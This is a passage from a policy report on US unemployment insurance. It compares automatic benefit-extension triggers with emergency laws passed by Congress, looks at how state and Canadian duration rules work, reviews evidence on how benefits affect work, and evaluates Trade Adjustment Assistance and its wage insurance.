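Twelve states still had not adopted the total-rate test in 2012, when it would have cost them nothing, so money doesn't explain every refusal. In ten of the twelve, Barack Obama's share of the 2008 vote was below the median. Acosta and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that some state governments believe longer benefits hurt the economy.

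Their own estimates give that belief some support. They compared states in similar economic conditions that had adopted different optional tests. Adding 13 weeks of benefits had almost no effect on unemployment where workers could already draw them for 60 weeks or more, but raised the unemployment rate by 0.28 percentage points where the existing maximum was shorter. The larger estimate is the relevant one for EB acting alone, which usually extends benefits from 26 weeks to 39. That estimate captures effects within a state but not national ones, such as the central bank's response, and it must be weighed against the income the benefits provide.

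In *Federal UI Hid the Shortcomings of State Extended Benefits*, Raderman (2022) counted 18 EB programmes that closed early after the pandemic because the state did not use the total-rate test. Total unemployment averaged 7.7% when they closed. New Jersey, with unemployment of 7.2%, could continue EB after full federal funding ended in September 2021 because it had adopted the test permanently. Neighbouring New York had a higher rate, 7.7%, but had to stop because it had tied the test to that funding.

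### Why the insured rate is a weak signal

States without the total-rate test depend on the number of people claiming benefits. That number leaves out people the insurance doesn't cover, workers who qualify but never apply, and people who have used up their regular benefits. Since the early 1980s it has also left out people drawing EB or an emergency extension, so the insured rate can fall simply because people have been out of work for longer.

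In October 2011, no state or territory had an insured unemployment rate as high as 5%. Nevada's was 3.51%, although its total unemployment rate was 12.9%. All 34 jurisdictions paying Extended Benefits (EB) had qualified through the total rate. Mississippi, which had not adopted the total-rate test, had a total rate of 10.4% but an insured rate of 3.06%, and it had last paid EB in 1983.

During the pandemic, a much larger share of unemployed people than usual claimed benefits, so the insured rate could start EB almost everywhere. The rate then fell as claimants moved to extended programmes. Minnesota's official rate was 4.80% when the state lost EB in December 2020. Bell and colleagues calculate that it would have been 7.41% if officials had counted people on extensions. About 25,000 Minnesotans were drawing EB in its final week. Across 32 states and territories where EB ended the same way,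 at least 314,841 people had claimed it before it closed. Many could move to a federal emergency programme, so the number who lost all their income is unknown.

Short regular benefits make the insured unemployment rate an even weaker signal. Suppose that each week 0.25% of covered workers lose their jobs and claim benefits, and that none of them finds work. In a state with 26 weeks of benefits, the insured rate rises to 0.25 × 26 = 6.5%, then levels off as the earliest claimants exhaust their benefits. In a state with 12 weeks, it can't rise above 3%, so it never reaches the 5% threshold, even though workers there lose their benefits sooner.

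Low take-up also makes triggers based on the insured unemployment rate less likely to fire. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for benefits. It also reports that claims in 2026 have not risen with unemployment. The National Employment Law Project's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* attributes much of that gap to state rules, including short benefits and restrictions on part-time workers. The national insured rate was 1.2% in July 2026, according to the Department of Labor (2026), and would have to more than quadruple to reach a 5% trigger.

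### States that tie regular benefits to unemployment

Some states, including Florida and North Carolina, apply a trigger to regular benefits, so their formulas affect people much earlier than the Extended Benefits (EB) program does.

Florida resets its maximum weeks of benefits once a year, based on the state's average unemployment rate for July to September. The new limit applies to claims filed in the following calendar year. Workers get up to 12 weeks if the rate is 5% or less, plus one week for each additional half point, up to 23 weeks at 10.5%. When unemployment passed 10% in the spring of 2020, the limit still reflected the summer of 2019, when the rate was about 3%, so everyone who claimed in 2020 got at most 12 weeks of regular state benefits. The maximum rose to 19 weeks for claims filed from January 2021, about nine months after the mass layoffs began. If the layoffs had begun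 in October, just after the measuring period, the increase would have taken 15 months.

North Carolina resets its maximum benefit duration every January and July, to between 12 and 20 weeks. The July 2020 reset did not help because it used unemployment figures for January to March, before most of the layoffs. In both states the indicator was adequate and the threshold was low enough, but the schedule delayed the response. Federal emergency benefits filled much of the gap.

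### Canada's regional rule

Canada's Employment Insurance also adjusts regular benefits, but every month and by region. Each of the country's 62 insurance regions uses a three-month average of its own unemployment rate. Under the standard rules, a worker needs 700 hours of insured work in the previous year to qualify where unemployment is 6% or less. The requirement falls in steps to 420 hours where unemployment is above 13%. Benefits last between 14 and 45 weeks, depending on the regional rate and the hours worked. Someone with 700 hours gets 14 weeks in a region at 6% and 20 weeks in a region at 9%.

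The rule has no look-back to earlier unemployment rates, so a region stuck at 9% keeps the longer benefits for as long as unemployment stays there. If the rate falls, benefits shorten by a few weeks instead of ending. The rule therefore avoids the sudden loss of benefits that Extended Benefits (EB) produced in 2012. It also lowers entry requirements, which helps workers who would otherwise not qualify and so would gain nothing from a longer duration.

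Canada's formula adjusts quickly to ordinary changes in unemployment, but ministers did not rely on it in the worst shock, when people across the country lost work at once. In March 2020 the government moved new claimants to a flat emergency payment. When it reopened the ordinary programme that autumn, it treated every region as if its unemployment rate were at least 13.1%.

Research on Canada has mostly examined how the rules affect work. The regional entry requirement lapsed for most of 1990 because Parliament had not renewed it in time, so workers in high-unemployment regions needed 14 weeks of work to qualify instead of as few as 10. Baker and Rea (1998) studied this change in *Employment Spells and Unemployment Insurance Eligibility Requirements* and found that jobs became significantly more likely to end in the week when the worker first qualified. Some employers and workers were evidently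 arranging jobs to last just long enough for the worker to qualify.

*The Long-Term Effects of a Generous Income Support Program* (Kuhn and Riddell, 2010) compares New Brunswick with neighbouring northern Maine. In 1990, about 6% of employed men in Maine's northernmost counties worked fewer than 26 weeks a year. Across the border, the figure was over 20%, and Kuhn and Riddell attribute about two thirds of the difference to New Brunswick's more generous unemployment insurance. Their comparison covers the whole system, so it can't isolate the effect of the regional formula. But it suggests that when benefits are higher wherever unemployment is permanently high, short seasonal jobs topped up with benefits can, over decades, become a normal way to earn a living.

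## Did emergency laws do better or worse than a rule would have?

In recent recessions, emergency extensions have provided far more of the extra relief than Extended Benefits (EB) has. Congdon and Vroman (2021), in *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions*, put EB payments between 2008 and 2013 at $29.5 billion and emergency payments at $230 billion. To find out whether a standing rule would have served workers better, researchers have to simulate the same recessions under a different law. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues did this in 2022, and part of what they found complicates the case for triggers.

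### Replaying two recessions

The researchers simulated people's working lives in each state from 1996 to 2019. In any week, a simulated person has a job, is on temporary layoff, is unemployed for another reason and eligible for benefits, is unemployed and ineligible, or is outside the labour force. The chance of moving from one position to another depends on current labour market conditions and the person's history, and the moves add up to the flows in official statistics. The simulation therefore shows how many people would have run out of regular benefits and how many extra weeks of benefits a given rule would have paid them.

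Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested 18 rules over the years 2001 to 2015, which cover two recessions and their aftermath. Every rule adds weeks according to the state's unemployment rate, on one of three scales:

| State unemployment rate | One tier | Three tiers | Four tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% to 6.5% | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 6.5% to 7.5% | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 7.5% to 8.5% | 26 | 39 | 39 |
| 8.5% or more | 26 | 52 | 52 |

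Some of the rules also start early. When the Sahm rule signals a national recession, they offer 26 or 52 extra weeks in every state for six months, whatever the local unemployment rate. When the trigger turns off, people already drawing extra weeks either lose the rest at once, as in EB (a hard landing), or keep some or all of them (a soft landing). Three scales, three early-start options (none, 26 weeks or 52) and two landings make 18 combinations.

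The early start uses national unemployment because state figures proved too noisy. After national unemployment met the half-point test, state unemployment rose by at least a point over the next six months in about half the cases, and it never fell. When Chodorow-Reich and colleagues applied the same test to each state separately, unemployment often stayed flat or fell afterwards. Some of those false alarms came from errors in the first estimates of state unemployment, which statisticians later corrected.

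### Congress reached weaker labour markets

The simulation measures how much long-term unemployment a policy covers and how well it targets benefits. For targeting, it averages the unemployment rate and the number of vacancies per unemployed worker across the places and months where people drew extra weeks of benefits, weighted by the number of recipients. A policy scores well on targeting if most of its money goes out when jobs are scarce.

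Congress's extensions covered about as many people as the four-tier rule would have without an early start, or the three-tier rule with a 26-week early start. But for the same total cost, Congress paid a larger share of the benefits in weak labour markets than any of the rules would have. Adding an early start never improved the targeting, because the Sahm rule can trigger one while unemployment is still low.

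This seems to contradict a federal advisory council, which in 1994 called emergency extensions "extremely inefficient" and said that they were neither well timed nor well targeted. The conclusions differ partly because they use different measures. The emergency programmes of 1991 and 2002 began after their recessions had ended, which is late if the aim is to stop a fall in output. But unemployment usually keeps rising after output recovers, so a law that misses the recession can still arrive while long-term joblessness is getting worse. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress enacted the 1991 programme eight months before unemployment peaked, and the 2002 programme also came before the peak.

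A policy can also get a better targeting score by starting later. Suppose two policies each pay for 100 weeks of benefits. One pays for 30 weeks when unemployment is 6% and 70 when it is 9%, an average of 8.1%. The other starts later and pays for all 100 at 9%. The later policy scores better, but people whose benefits run out when unemployment is 6% get nothing from it. Whether that is a fault depends on how easily they could have found work.

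Congress's emergency relief also followed rules. The 2008 programme began with 13 weeks for every state, but from that November it gave more to states with higher unemployment. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Unemployment Compensation (EUC08)* (2014) describes how the formula changed. By late 2009 a state with 8.5% unemployment could offer 53 weeks, and in 2012 Congress raised several thresholds and cut the number of weeks as the economy recovered. The simulation therefore compares rules fixed in advance with rules that legislators wrote after the shock and then kept revising. Its result suggests that the revisions helped, at least in two recessions in which Congress did act.

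### Lapses and a sudden end

Averages over fifteen years hide what happened from one month to the next. The 2008 programme had an expiry date, and Congress amended the law eleven times before it finally ended. Five times the authority to pay ran out before Congress renewed it:

| Lapse began | Length in days |
|---|---|
| February 27, 2010 | 2 |
| April 3, 2010 | 11 |
| June 2, 2010 | 49 |
| November 30, 2010 | 16 |
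| December 29, 2012 | 3 |

Congress backdated the renewals after the longer lapses, so most people eventually got their money, but too late for bills due during the lapse. The 49-day lapse cut off more than 2.5 million people (Leonard 2010, *President Obama Signs Unemployment Benefits Extension*). They had to reapply, and many faced up to several more weeks without back payments. People had usually stopped filing claims at the deadline, so state agencies learned to tell them to keep filing during a lapse.

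The emergency programme ended for good on December 28, 2013, and people in every state who were partway through their benefits lost the remaining weeks. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues describe a fall from 67 potential extra weeks to none. The programme itself had been offering 14 weeks in states with unemployment below 6% and up to 47 where it was at least 9%. Congdon and Vroman cite research that found a 13 percentage point rise in the poverty rate of families who used up their benefits in this period.

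Chodorow-Reich and colleagues favour rules despite their own targeting result, mainly because workers can plan their spending and job search around a known formula, whereas under emergency laws they have to guess what Congress will do. *Discretionary Extensions to Unemployment-Insurance Compensation and Some Potential Costs* (2023) tracks Google searches for "unemployment benefits extension" after the pandemic began and finds spikes around the dates when benefits might stop. Under a trigger, claimants still have to forecast the unemployment rate, but statisticians publish it every month and it usually changes gradually.

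Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession*, also found that Congress had more trouble deciding how long to help than when to start. Their rule would replace all the broad stimulus of the last two recessions. It would send money to households once unemployment is half a percentage point higher than three months earlier, pay more the further unemployment has risen, and stop when the rate falls below 5%.

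| | Rule's payments | Cost of the rule | Cost of what Congress passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Recession | July 2008 to mid-2015 | $2.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| COVID-19 recession | May 2020 to March 2022 | $1.9 trillion | $5.1 trillion |

The rule would not have been faster. Congress had passed tax rebates five months before July 2008, emergency unemployment benefits began that same month, and the main pandemic law came in March 2020. But the rule would have changed the total paid. Unemployment would have fallen somewhat faster after 2009, and core inflation, which peaked near 6% after the pandemic, would have stayed below 4%. Jobs would have recovered more slowly after the pandemic, with unemployment above 4% until spring 2023 instead of the end of 2021. The inflation result assumes that the economy had little spare capacity in 2021. With more capacity, Dynan and Elmendorf find that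 the rule would have made little difference to prices. Their payments also go to households in general, so the exercise is better evidence about national spending than about people who have lost their jobs.

### Why automation looks expensive on paper

A rule that costs about as much as Congress already spends still looks expensive, because the Congressional Budget Office's baseline includes no future emergency extensions. Suppose the rule would pay out $200 billion in a recession, and the budget office puts the chance of a recession in the next ten years at 50%. The rule's official cost is then $100 billion. If Congress would certainly have passed the same relief anyway, the rule adds nothing to spending. If there is an 80% chance that it would have, the rule adds $20 billion on average. Legislators still have to defend the $100 billion, and in a year of low unemployment they can't point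 to any benefits voters are receiving from the rule.

Emergency laws often pass without any provision to offset their cost. Congress did pay for some extensions. A November 2009 law, for instance, covered $2.42 billion of new benefits by prolonging a surtax on employers to raise $2.58 billion. But the Congressional Research Service lists no offsetting savings for any of the four renewals in 2010. A legislator who wants to pass relief without a fight over how to pay for it may do better to wait for a crisis.

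The claim that a rule costs nothing assumes that Congress would act without one, but much of the case for a rule is that Congress might not. Supporters of triggers tend to overlook this conflict. In the example, helping people in the recessions that Congress would have ignored costs $20 billion, which may be money well spent but is still a cost.

The near-zero figure also depends on the trigger's design. A trigger with low thresholds and no firm end can cost far more than discretion. *Automatic Stimulus* (2022), a critical study from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, found that a more generous Senate proposal would have kept federal benefits available in all states for nearly two years longer than Congress did after the 2007–09 recession. In a handful of states, benefits would still have been available just before the pandemic, when national unemployment was at its lowest since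 the 1960s.

### The pandemic: a fast law and slow payments

In March 2020 Congress legislated within weeks, before official statistics showed the damage. No trigger based on unemployment could have acted that quickly. Paying people was harder than passing the law. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, a brief by Evermore (2026) for the National Employment Law Project, reports that new claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, compared with a previous record of 695,000. Nearly every state's computer system crashed that April.

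Congress gave the states three new programmes to run on those systems: extra weeks of benefits, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, and an additional $600 in every weekly payment. The Labor Department issued its first instructions within days and then revised them repeatedly. By May, international crime rings were filing false claims, and some states stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the fraud. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, estimated in 2023 that fraud had totalled between $100 billion and $135 billion.

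The overpayment figures also include honest claimants. Several states had asked people only once whether COVID-19 was the reason they were out of work. That autumn the Labor Department told states that they needed a reason for every week. States had to go back over the whole year and treat anyone who did not reply to their request as overpaid, even if it had never reached them. At first the law did not let states waive these debts.

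Each expiry date in the emergency laws added work. The $600 supplement ended in July 2020, and President Trump announced a partial replacement on August 8. By the time its money ran out on September 5, fewer than half the states had it running. Congress also gave people who had used up regular benefits a longer extension, raising it from 13 weeks to 24 in December and to 53 in March 2021 (*Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States*). The December renewal came within days of the deadline, and payments still paused while states reprogrammed their computers. Administrative work has continued for years after the programmes ended, and the Department of Labor's *UIPL No. 11-26* offers states money for it until June 2027.

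Despite these problems, the programmes paid $850 billion to 53 million people, by Evermore's count. A law already on the books would have given states time to write the software, settle the eligibility questions and test their fraud checks. But it would not have replaced old computers or hired staff, and ordinary claims alone would have strained the existing computers and staff. If Congress passed a trigger without funding the agencies that must carry it out, workers would wait for the claims office instead of for Congress.

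### The states that left early

The pandemic programmes had no economic test for when to end. Congress set September 6, 2021 as the end date, but about half the states withdrew earlier. Montana announced its withdrawal on May 4, and other states with Republican governors followed, arguing that the benefits were keeping people from taking jobs. Courts in Indiana and Maryland ordered their states to continue some or all of the payments, according to Whittaker and Isaacs (2022) in *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits During Covid-19 Recession*.

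In *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2021) used the split between states to study the effects of ending benefits early, following the bank records of people who had been drawing them in the spring. By early August, employment among those in the withdrawing states had risen by 4.4 percentage points more than among similar people elsewhere. Their benefits had fallen by $278 a week on average, their earnings had risen by $14, and their spending had dropped by $145. The withdrawal moved some people into work, but for each dollar of benefits lost, the group gained about 5 cents in earnings and cut its spending by about 50 cents.

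Holzer and colleagues (2021), whom Dynan and Elmendorf cite, put more weight on the harm to employment and found that the larger pandemic benefits raised unemployment and slowed the return to work. Both studies found an effect in the same direction. The bank records also show that the new jobs replaced little of the lost income, at least in the first two months.

The episode also shows that a state can stop federal emergency benefits by leaving the agreement with the Labor Department under which it pays them. North Carolina had already lost the earlier emergency programme in July 2013, six months before other states, because it cut its own weekly benefits and so broke the terms of its agreement. If a new federal trigger relied on the same agreements, a governor who disliked the relief could still end it in their state.

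### What does a false alarm cost?

Money paid out on a false alarm still goes to people who have been out of work for months, so it is not wasted. The loss comes from any work that people put off because benefits last longer, and economists disagree widely about how much work that is.

The strongest evidence that benefit length has a large effect on time without work comes from sudden cuts. In April 2011 Missouri shortened its regular benefits from 26 weeks to 20. The length of federal benefits depended on the length of state benefits, so new claimants lost 16 weeks in all. *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply* (Johnston and Mas, 2018) compared people who claimed just before and just after the change. Each month of benefits removed shortened the time without work by about 0.3 months, or roughly five weeks for the whole cut. The state's unemployment rate fell by about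 as much as these individual responses implied, so people who found work sooner do not seem to have taken jobs from others.

Hagedorn, Manovskii and Mitman (2015), in *The Impact of Unemployment Benefit Extensions on Employment*, studied the national cut-off of December 2013. Some states lost many more weeks of benefits than their neighbours, so they compared counties on either side of state borders. They concluded that the cut raised employment by about two million during 2014. An effect that large requires employers to respond as well as jobseekers, for instance by creating more vacancies when workers will accept lower pay. The comparison is also valid only if nothing else changed differently across those borders at the same time.

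Other study designs give much smaller estimates. *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) uses errors in the official data. When statisticians overestimated a state's unemployment, its workers got longer benefits than the true rate justified, making it possible to separate the effect of the benefits from that of the slump. On this evidence, the increase from 26 weeks to 99 raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. *Control VAR* (2025) points out that such errors produce only short-lived differences in benefits, so employers may react less than they would to a lasting extension.

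A 2011 study by Jesse Rothstein, included in Congdon and Vroman's review, estimated that benefit extensions raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points when it was about 9%. Most of that increase came from people who kept looking for work instead of giving up, which raises the unemployment rate without reducing employment. In Gorn and Trigari's model, by contrast, from *Assessing the Stabilizing Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, the extensions lowered unemployment by up to 0.36 points in the Great Recession because recipients' spending supported other people's jobs.

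Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2024) found in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* that the pandemic's weekly supplements raised spending a great deal and slowed job-finding only a little. They studied larger payments rather than longer-lasting ones, at a time when many employers were closed, so their result is a weak guide to the effects of extra weeks of benefits in normal times.

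Acosta and colleagues found that extensions raise unemployment when benefits are short, but hardly at all when they are already long. That would reconcile some of these results, but it fits Missouri badly, because workers there could draw benefits for well over a year before the cut. The dispute remains open, though most estimates for the Great Recession are small compared with unemployment at the time. A false alarm is different because it happens when benefits are at their ordinary length, and Acosta and colleagues found that 13 extra weeks then raise unemployment by 0.28 points.

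In a state with a labour force of 3 million, that would mean 8,400 more people out of work. If each would have earned $900 a week, a 13-week false alarm would cost about $98 million in lost wages. The estimate from data errors, scaled down, is at most 0.05 points, or about 1,600 people and $19 million. Both figures are probably too high for a short alarm, because the effect takes time to build and some of the people counted would otherwise have stopped looking for work rather than found a job.

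The gain from starting early is limited too. *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* notes that early in a recession few people have been unemployed long enough for extra weeks of benefits to add much to national spending. The few who have run out of benefits still need an income. Thirteen weeks, the amount in the lowest of the four tiers, would cover them at modest risk. An early trigger that released 52 weeks in every state would commit the government to much more aid based on much weaker evidence.

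## What did Trade Adjustment Assistance show about relief decided case by case?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) could support displaced workers for longer than most emergency extensions have, and it also paid for training. But workers got this help only after officials agreed that foreign trade had caused the layoff.

### From layoff to payment

If a furniture factory lays off its workers because shops have switched to imports, somebody has to petition the Labor Department within a year. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) reports that groups of three or more workers filed 38% of petitions, companies 36%, and unions and state career centres 13% each. A supervisor in Washington assigns the petition to an investigator, who can subpoena the firm's records. The investigator checks whether imports cut the firm's sales or the firm moved production abroad. Since 2002 a firm has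 also qualified if it supplied or bought from another firm hurt by trade.

Under the 2002 rules, the department had 40 days to decide on a petition, as Dolfin and Schochet (2012) explain in *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*. A certification covered everyone who lost a job at the plant from one year before the petition to two years after the decision, regardless of who had filed the petition. The state agency then got the workers' names from the employer and wrote to them, and each worker had to apply separately. To receive income support, workers needed 26 weeks of work at the firm in the year before the layoff. They also had to enrol in training, or get a waiver, within 8 weeks of certification or 16 weeks of the layoff, whichever was later. The payments equalled the worker's unemployment benefit and started when that benefit ran out.

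The table follows two workers with 26 weeks of regular benefits. It assumes that the department met its deadline.

| | Petition filed soon after the layoff | Petition filed near the one-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Petition filed | Week 4 | Week 50 |
| Certification | Week 10 | Week 56 |
| Regular benefits run out | Week 26 | Week 26 |
| Last week to enrol in training | Week 18 | Week 64 |
| Weeks without benefits before certification | 0 | 30 |

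The investigation takes six weeks in both columns. The gap in the second column is long because workers wait for somebody to file, and a deadline for officials can't shorten that wait. The worker in the first column loses no income but has to choose a new occupation within about four months of being laid off.

Many workers lost their jobs after the department had already certified their plant, so TAA worked almost like an automatic programme for them. About 28% of the participants Dolfin and Schochet studied had lost their jobs more than 90 days before certification. The wait for certification therefore fell mainly on the first people laid off at each plant. It probably mattered to them, since workers who entered training sooner tended to do better afterwards. However, D'Amico and Schochet (2012) warn in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* that their analysis does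 not show that speed was the reason.

### How much depended on the officials

The 1962 law gave workers aid only if imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. For more than six years after the programme began, the federal tariff commission approved none of the 26 applications workers filed. Equitable Growth blames the strict wording of the law, the commission's even stricter reading of it, and neglect by the White House. The commission approved its first applications in November 1969 and then became more lenient, although the law had not changed.

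Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide. They certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. Officials approved 65% of claims in the late 1970s and 81% in 1980, but fewer than 15% in 1981 and 1982. Congress had cut the size of the payments at President Reagan's request, but Equitable Growth links the fall in approvals to the new administration's harder line on claims. Some of the later petitions may have been weaker, but it is hard to believe that this alone explains a drop of more than 65 percentage points in a year.

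The refusals also discouraged people from applying. One expert at the time thought that many workers had wrongly concluded that the programme no longer existed. Extended Benefits (EB) has had no comparable problem, because its formula works the same way under every president. States could change which tests they used, but no official could disregard an unemployment rate that met them.

Decisions also varied between officials in the same administration. Hyman found that some investigators were much more willing than others to approve petitions from the same industry, so the chances of workers with equally good cases depended on who received the file. Between 1974 and 2016 the department received petitions covering an estimated 8.2 million workers and approved petitions covering about 63% of them.

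The Labor Department's interpretation of the statute shut out whole groups of workers. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) reports that in the early 2000s the department read the law as excluding most service workers and rejected a petition from information technology workers. Congress extended eligibility to service workers in 2009 and made the benefits more generous. The recession also added to demand, and in fiscal year 2010 the department certified about 280,000 workers, the most since 1980.

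### Closed to newcomers since 2022

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms*, Congress usually renewed TAA alongside laws that lowered trade barriers. It had passed no such package by the time the last authorisation ran out. The programme reverted to narrower terms in July 2021, and a year later the Labor Department had to stop investigating petitions.

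People kept filing petitions. By April 21, 2025, the department had received 1,272, covering an estimated 208,705 workers, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. At the long-run approval rate, about 130,000 of those workers would have qualified. The number who lost out may be higher, because many others must have known filing was pointless.

As of 2026, the programme has not reopened, but workers certified before the lapse keep a lifetime right to training. The 1,200 people who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel plant closed in 2016 can still claim it, and states must maintain the programme even if nobody uses it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $28.8 million, compared with the $597 million Congress provided in 2021. When regular funding lapsed at the start of fiscal year 2026, the department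 moved $12.5 million from another account to cover these workers because they have a legal entitlement, according to its *Advances to the Unemployment Trust Fund*. Someone laid off in July 2022 has no such entitlement, even if workers from a similar plant were certified a month earlier.

Democrats in both chambers want to revive TAA. The Senate's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Reauthorization Act of 2025* went to the Finance Committee in April 2025. The House's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) followed in March 2026, with 29 sponsors, and was still in committee in September. The House bill would let a single worker or an organisation that runs retraining file a petition. That would make filing easier, but relief would still require a petition. The Trump administration wants to end the programme.

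### How many displaced workers did it reach?

From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Equitable Growth compares those figures with an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. The losses did lasting damage to the places where they were concentrated.

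The comparison understates TAA's reach, because one number is annual and the other is a total. Had TAA covered 130,000 people every year for eight years, it would have reached about a million. But coverage only meant that a worker could apply, and it included people displaced by trade with other countries. D'Amico and Schochet found that about half of eligible workers received a significant benefit, such as income support, training or a health insurance tax credit. Even on generous assumptions, then, about 500,000 workers would have received one, a quarter of the highest estimate of jobs lost to China alone.

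Some eligible workers did not need Trade Adjustment Assistance because they soon found other jobs. Others missed out because nobody filed a petition for their plant, an investigator denied it, the letter never reached them, or they missed the training deadline. These losses compound. Suppose somebody files for 70% of the workers who should qualify, an invented figure because nobody knows how many plants had no petition. If officials approve 63% of those workers and half of the approved take up a benefit, the programme reaches 0.70 × 0.63 × 0.50, or 22%, of the workers who should qualify. A programme can therefore lose most of its intended recipients without losing more than half at any one stage.

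A benefit with narrower eligibility could reach very few workers. When Congress added wage insurance in 2002, it limited the benefit to workers aged 50 and over who earned no more than $50,000 in a new full-time job. They had to find that job within 26 weeks, and their group had to show that its members lacked easily transferable skills. Fewer than half the states had the scheme running by 2003. Brainard and colleagues report that 288 people enrolled that year.

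### Did it help the people it reached?

The Labor Department commissioned its main evaluation of TAA from the research firms Social Policy Research Associates and Mathematica. The firms compared 2,054 participants with 1,796 other unemployment claimants from manufacturing who were ineligible. They could not assign workers to TAA at random because the law entitled eligible people to it, so they matched the groups on age, education, earnings, previous job, local unemployment and many other characteristics. Most of the workers had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, and the firms followed them for about four years.

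Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, compared with 6 weeks for nonparticipants. They worked and earned much less in the first two years. By the fourth year they worked almost as much, 33 weeks compared with 35, but earned about $3,300 less. Of those who had trained for an occupation and were working in the fourth year, only 37% worked in that occupation.

Dolfin and Schochet estimated the net cost to society over the whole period at $53,802 per participant. Participants bore about half of that, because their extra benefits did not make up for their lost earnings, and taxpayers and everyone else bore the rest. To gain overall across their lifetimes, participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement.

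The estimate depends heavily on who counts as a similar worker. Someone who finds a good job within a month has little reason to start a two-year course, so participants probably included more people who were struggling in ways the matching didn't account for. When the evaluators looked only at workers who had used up their regular benefits, the net cost fell to $27,494. That comparison has the opposite flaw. About 80% of participants used up their benefits, compared with 45% of the others, and some probably did so because TAA offered more support afterwards. Dolfin and Schochet think the true net cost lies between the two estimates.

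Hyman avoided much of this problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. A worker's prospects should have little to do with which investigator handles the petition, so if the workers with lenient investigators later earned more, TAA is the likely reason. Hyman linked petitions to the earnings records of about 300,000 displaced workers and found that approval raised total earnings over ten years by about $50,000. The workers gave up about $10,000 while training, and a third of the eventual gain came from higher wages rather than more time in work.

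By the tenth year, approved and refused workers were earning about the same. The advantage faded only in states where training was short, so Hyman suspects that quick courses taught skills that soon went out of date. A later version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, published by the Census Bureau in 2022, reports the same gain and the same fading. After including the programme's cost, Hyman estimates an annual return of between zero and 9.1%, so TAA may only have broken even, even by this favourable study's estimate.

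### Why the two evaluations disagree

A four-year study is bound to understate the benefits of long training. The median course lasted nearly 1.4 years and many people did not start right away, which left perhaps two years for any benefit to appear. But the length of the follow-up can't be the whole explanation. Hyman found that the gains were largest soon after training and then shrank, so some of them should have shown up in the fourth year.

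Timing probably explains much of the rest. About half of the trainees in the Mathematica study finished after the Great Recession had begun, while most of the workers they were compared with had gone back to work before it. Hyman's data cover two decades of good and bad labour markets. Some of the $53,802 may therefore be due to trainees finishing their courses in 2008 or 2009. Any programme that takes people out of the labour market for a year or more still runs that risk, and can't avoid it if the layoffs themselves come with a recession.

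The studies also cover different people. About half the participants in the Mathematica evaluation drew income support without TAA-funded training, and they fared worse than the trainees. Hyman could match only some of the plants, mostly rural, stand-alone factories, and left out people laid off after the decision. Hyman's method is also most informative about borderline petitions, which one investigator would approve and another refuse, and less informative about workers whose claims were obviously good.

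Hyman's study provides better evidence on whether approval raised earnings, because it depends less on finding a closely comparable non-participant for each participant. The Mathematica evaluation accounts more fully for what participants and taxpayers lost before any gains appeared. Neither study supports the common view that retraining displaced workers is useless or shows that TAA's benefits far exceeded its costs.

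### Wage insurance at age 50

The results for TAA's wage insurance are more encouraging. By 2009 Congress had relaxed the scheme's conditions. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms to compare people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. The two groups should be much alike, except that only the older workers could get wage insurance.

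Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To remove this effect, the researchers measured the same age gap among workers whose TAA petitions had failed and subtracted it. Those workers faced the change in disability rules but had no wage insurance.

Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four. Not counting the insurance payments, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more during those four years than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630. Nearly all the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people settled for worse jobs, and the effect was about the same where unemployment was high as where it was low. They calculate that the government more than recovered its money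 through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits.

That last result may not carry over to a larger programme. If millions of people had wage insurance, some would take jobs that other jobseekers would have got. The savings could also be smaller outside TAA, because an early return to work saves the government more when a worker is eligible for up to 130 weeks of income support than when they are eligible for 26 weeks of benefits. All the evidence concerns people of about 50, who have less time to benefit from a two-year course. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may lead to similar long-run employment and earnings, in which case the main advantage of wage insurance is that people reach those levels sooner.

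Trials in Canada and Germany were much less successful.

| | United States (TAA) | Canada (pilot) | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the wage loss covered | 50% for two years | 75% for two years | 50%, then 30% in the second year |
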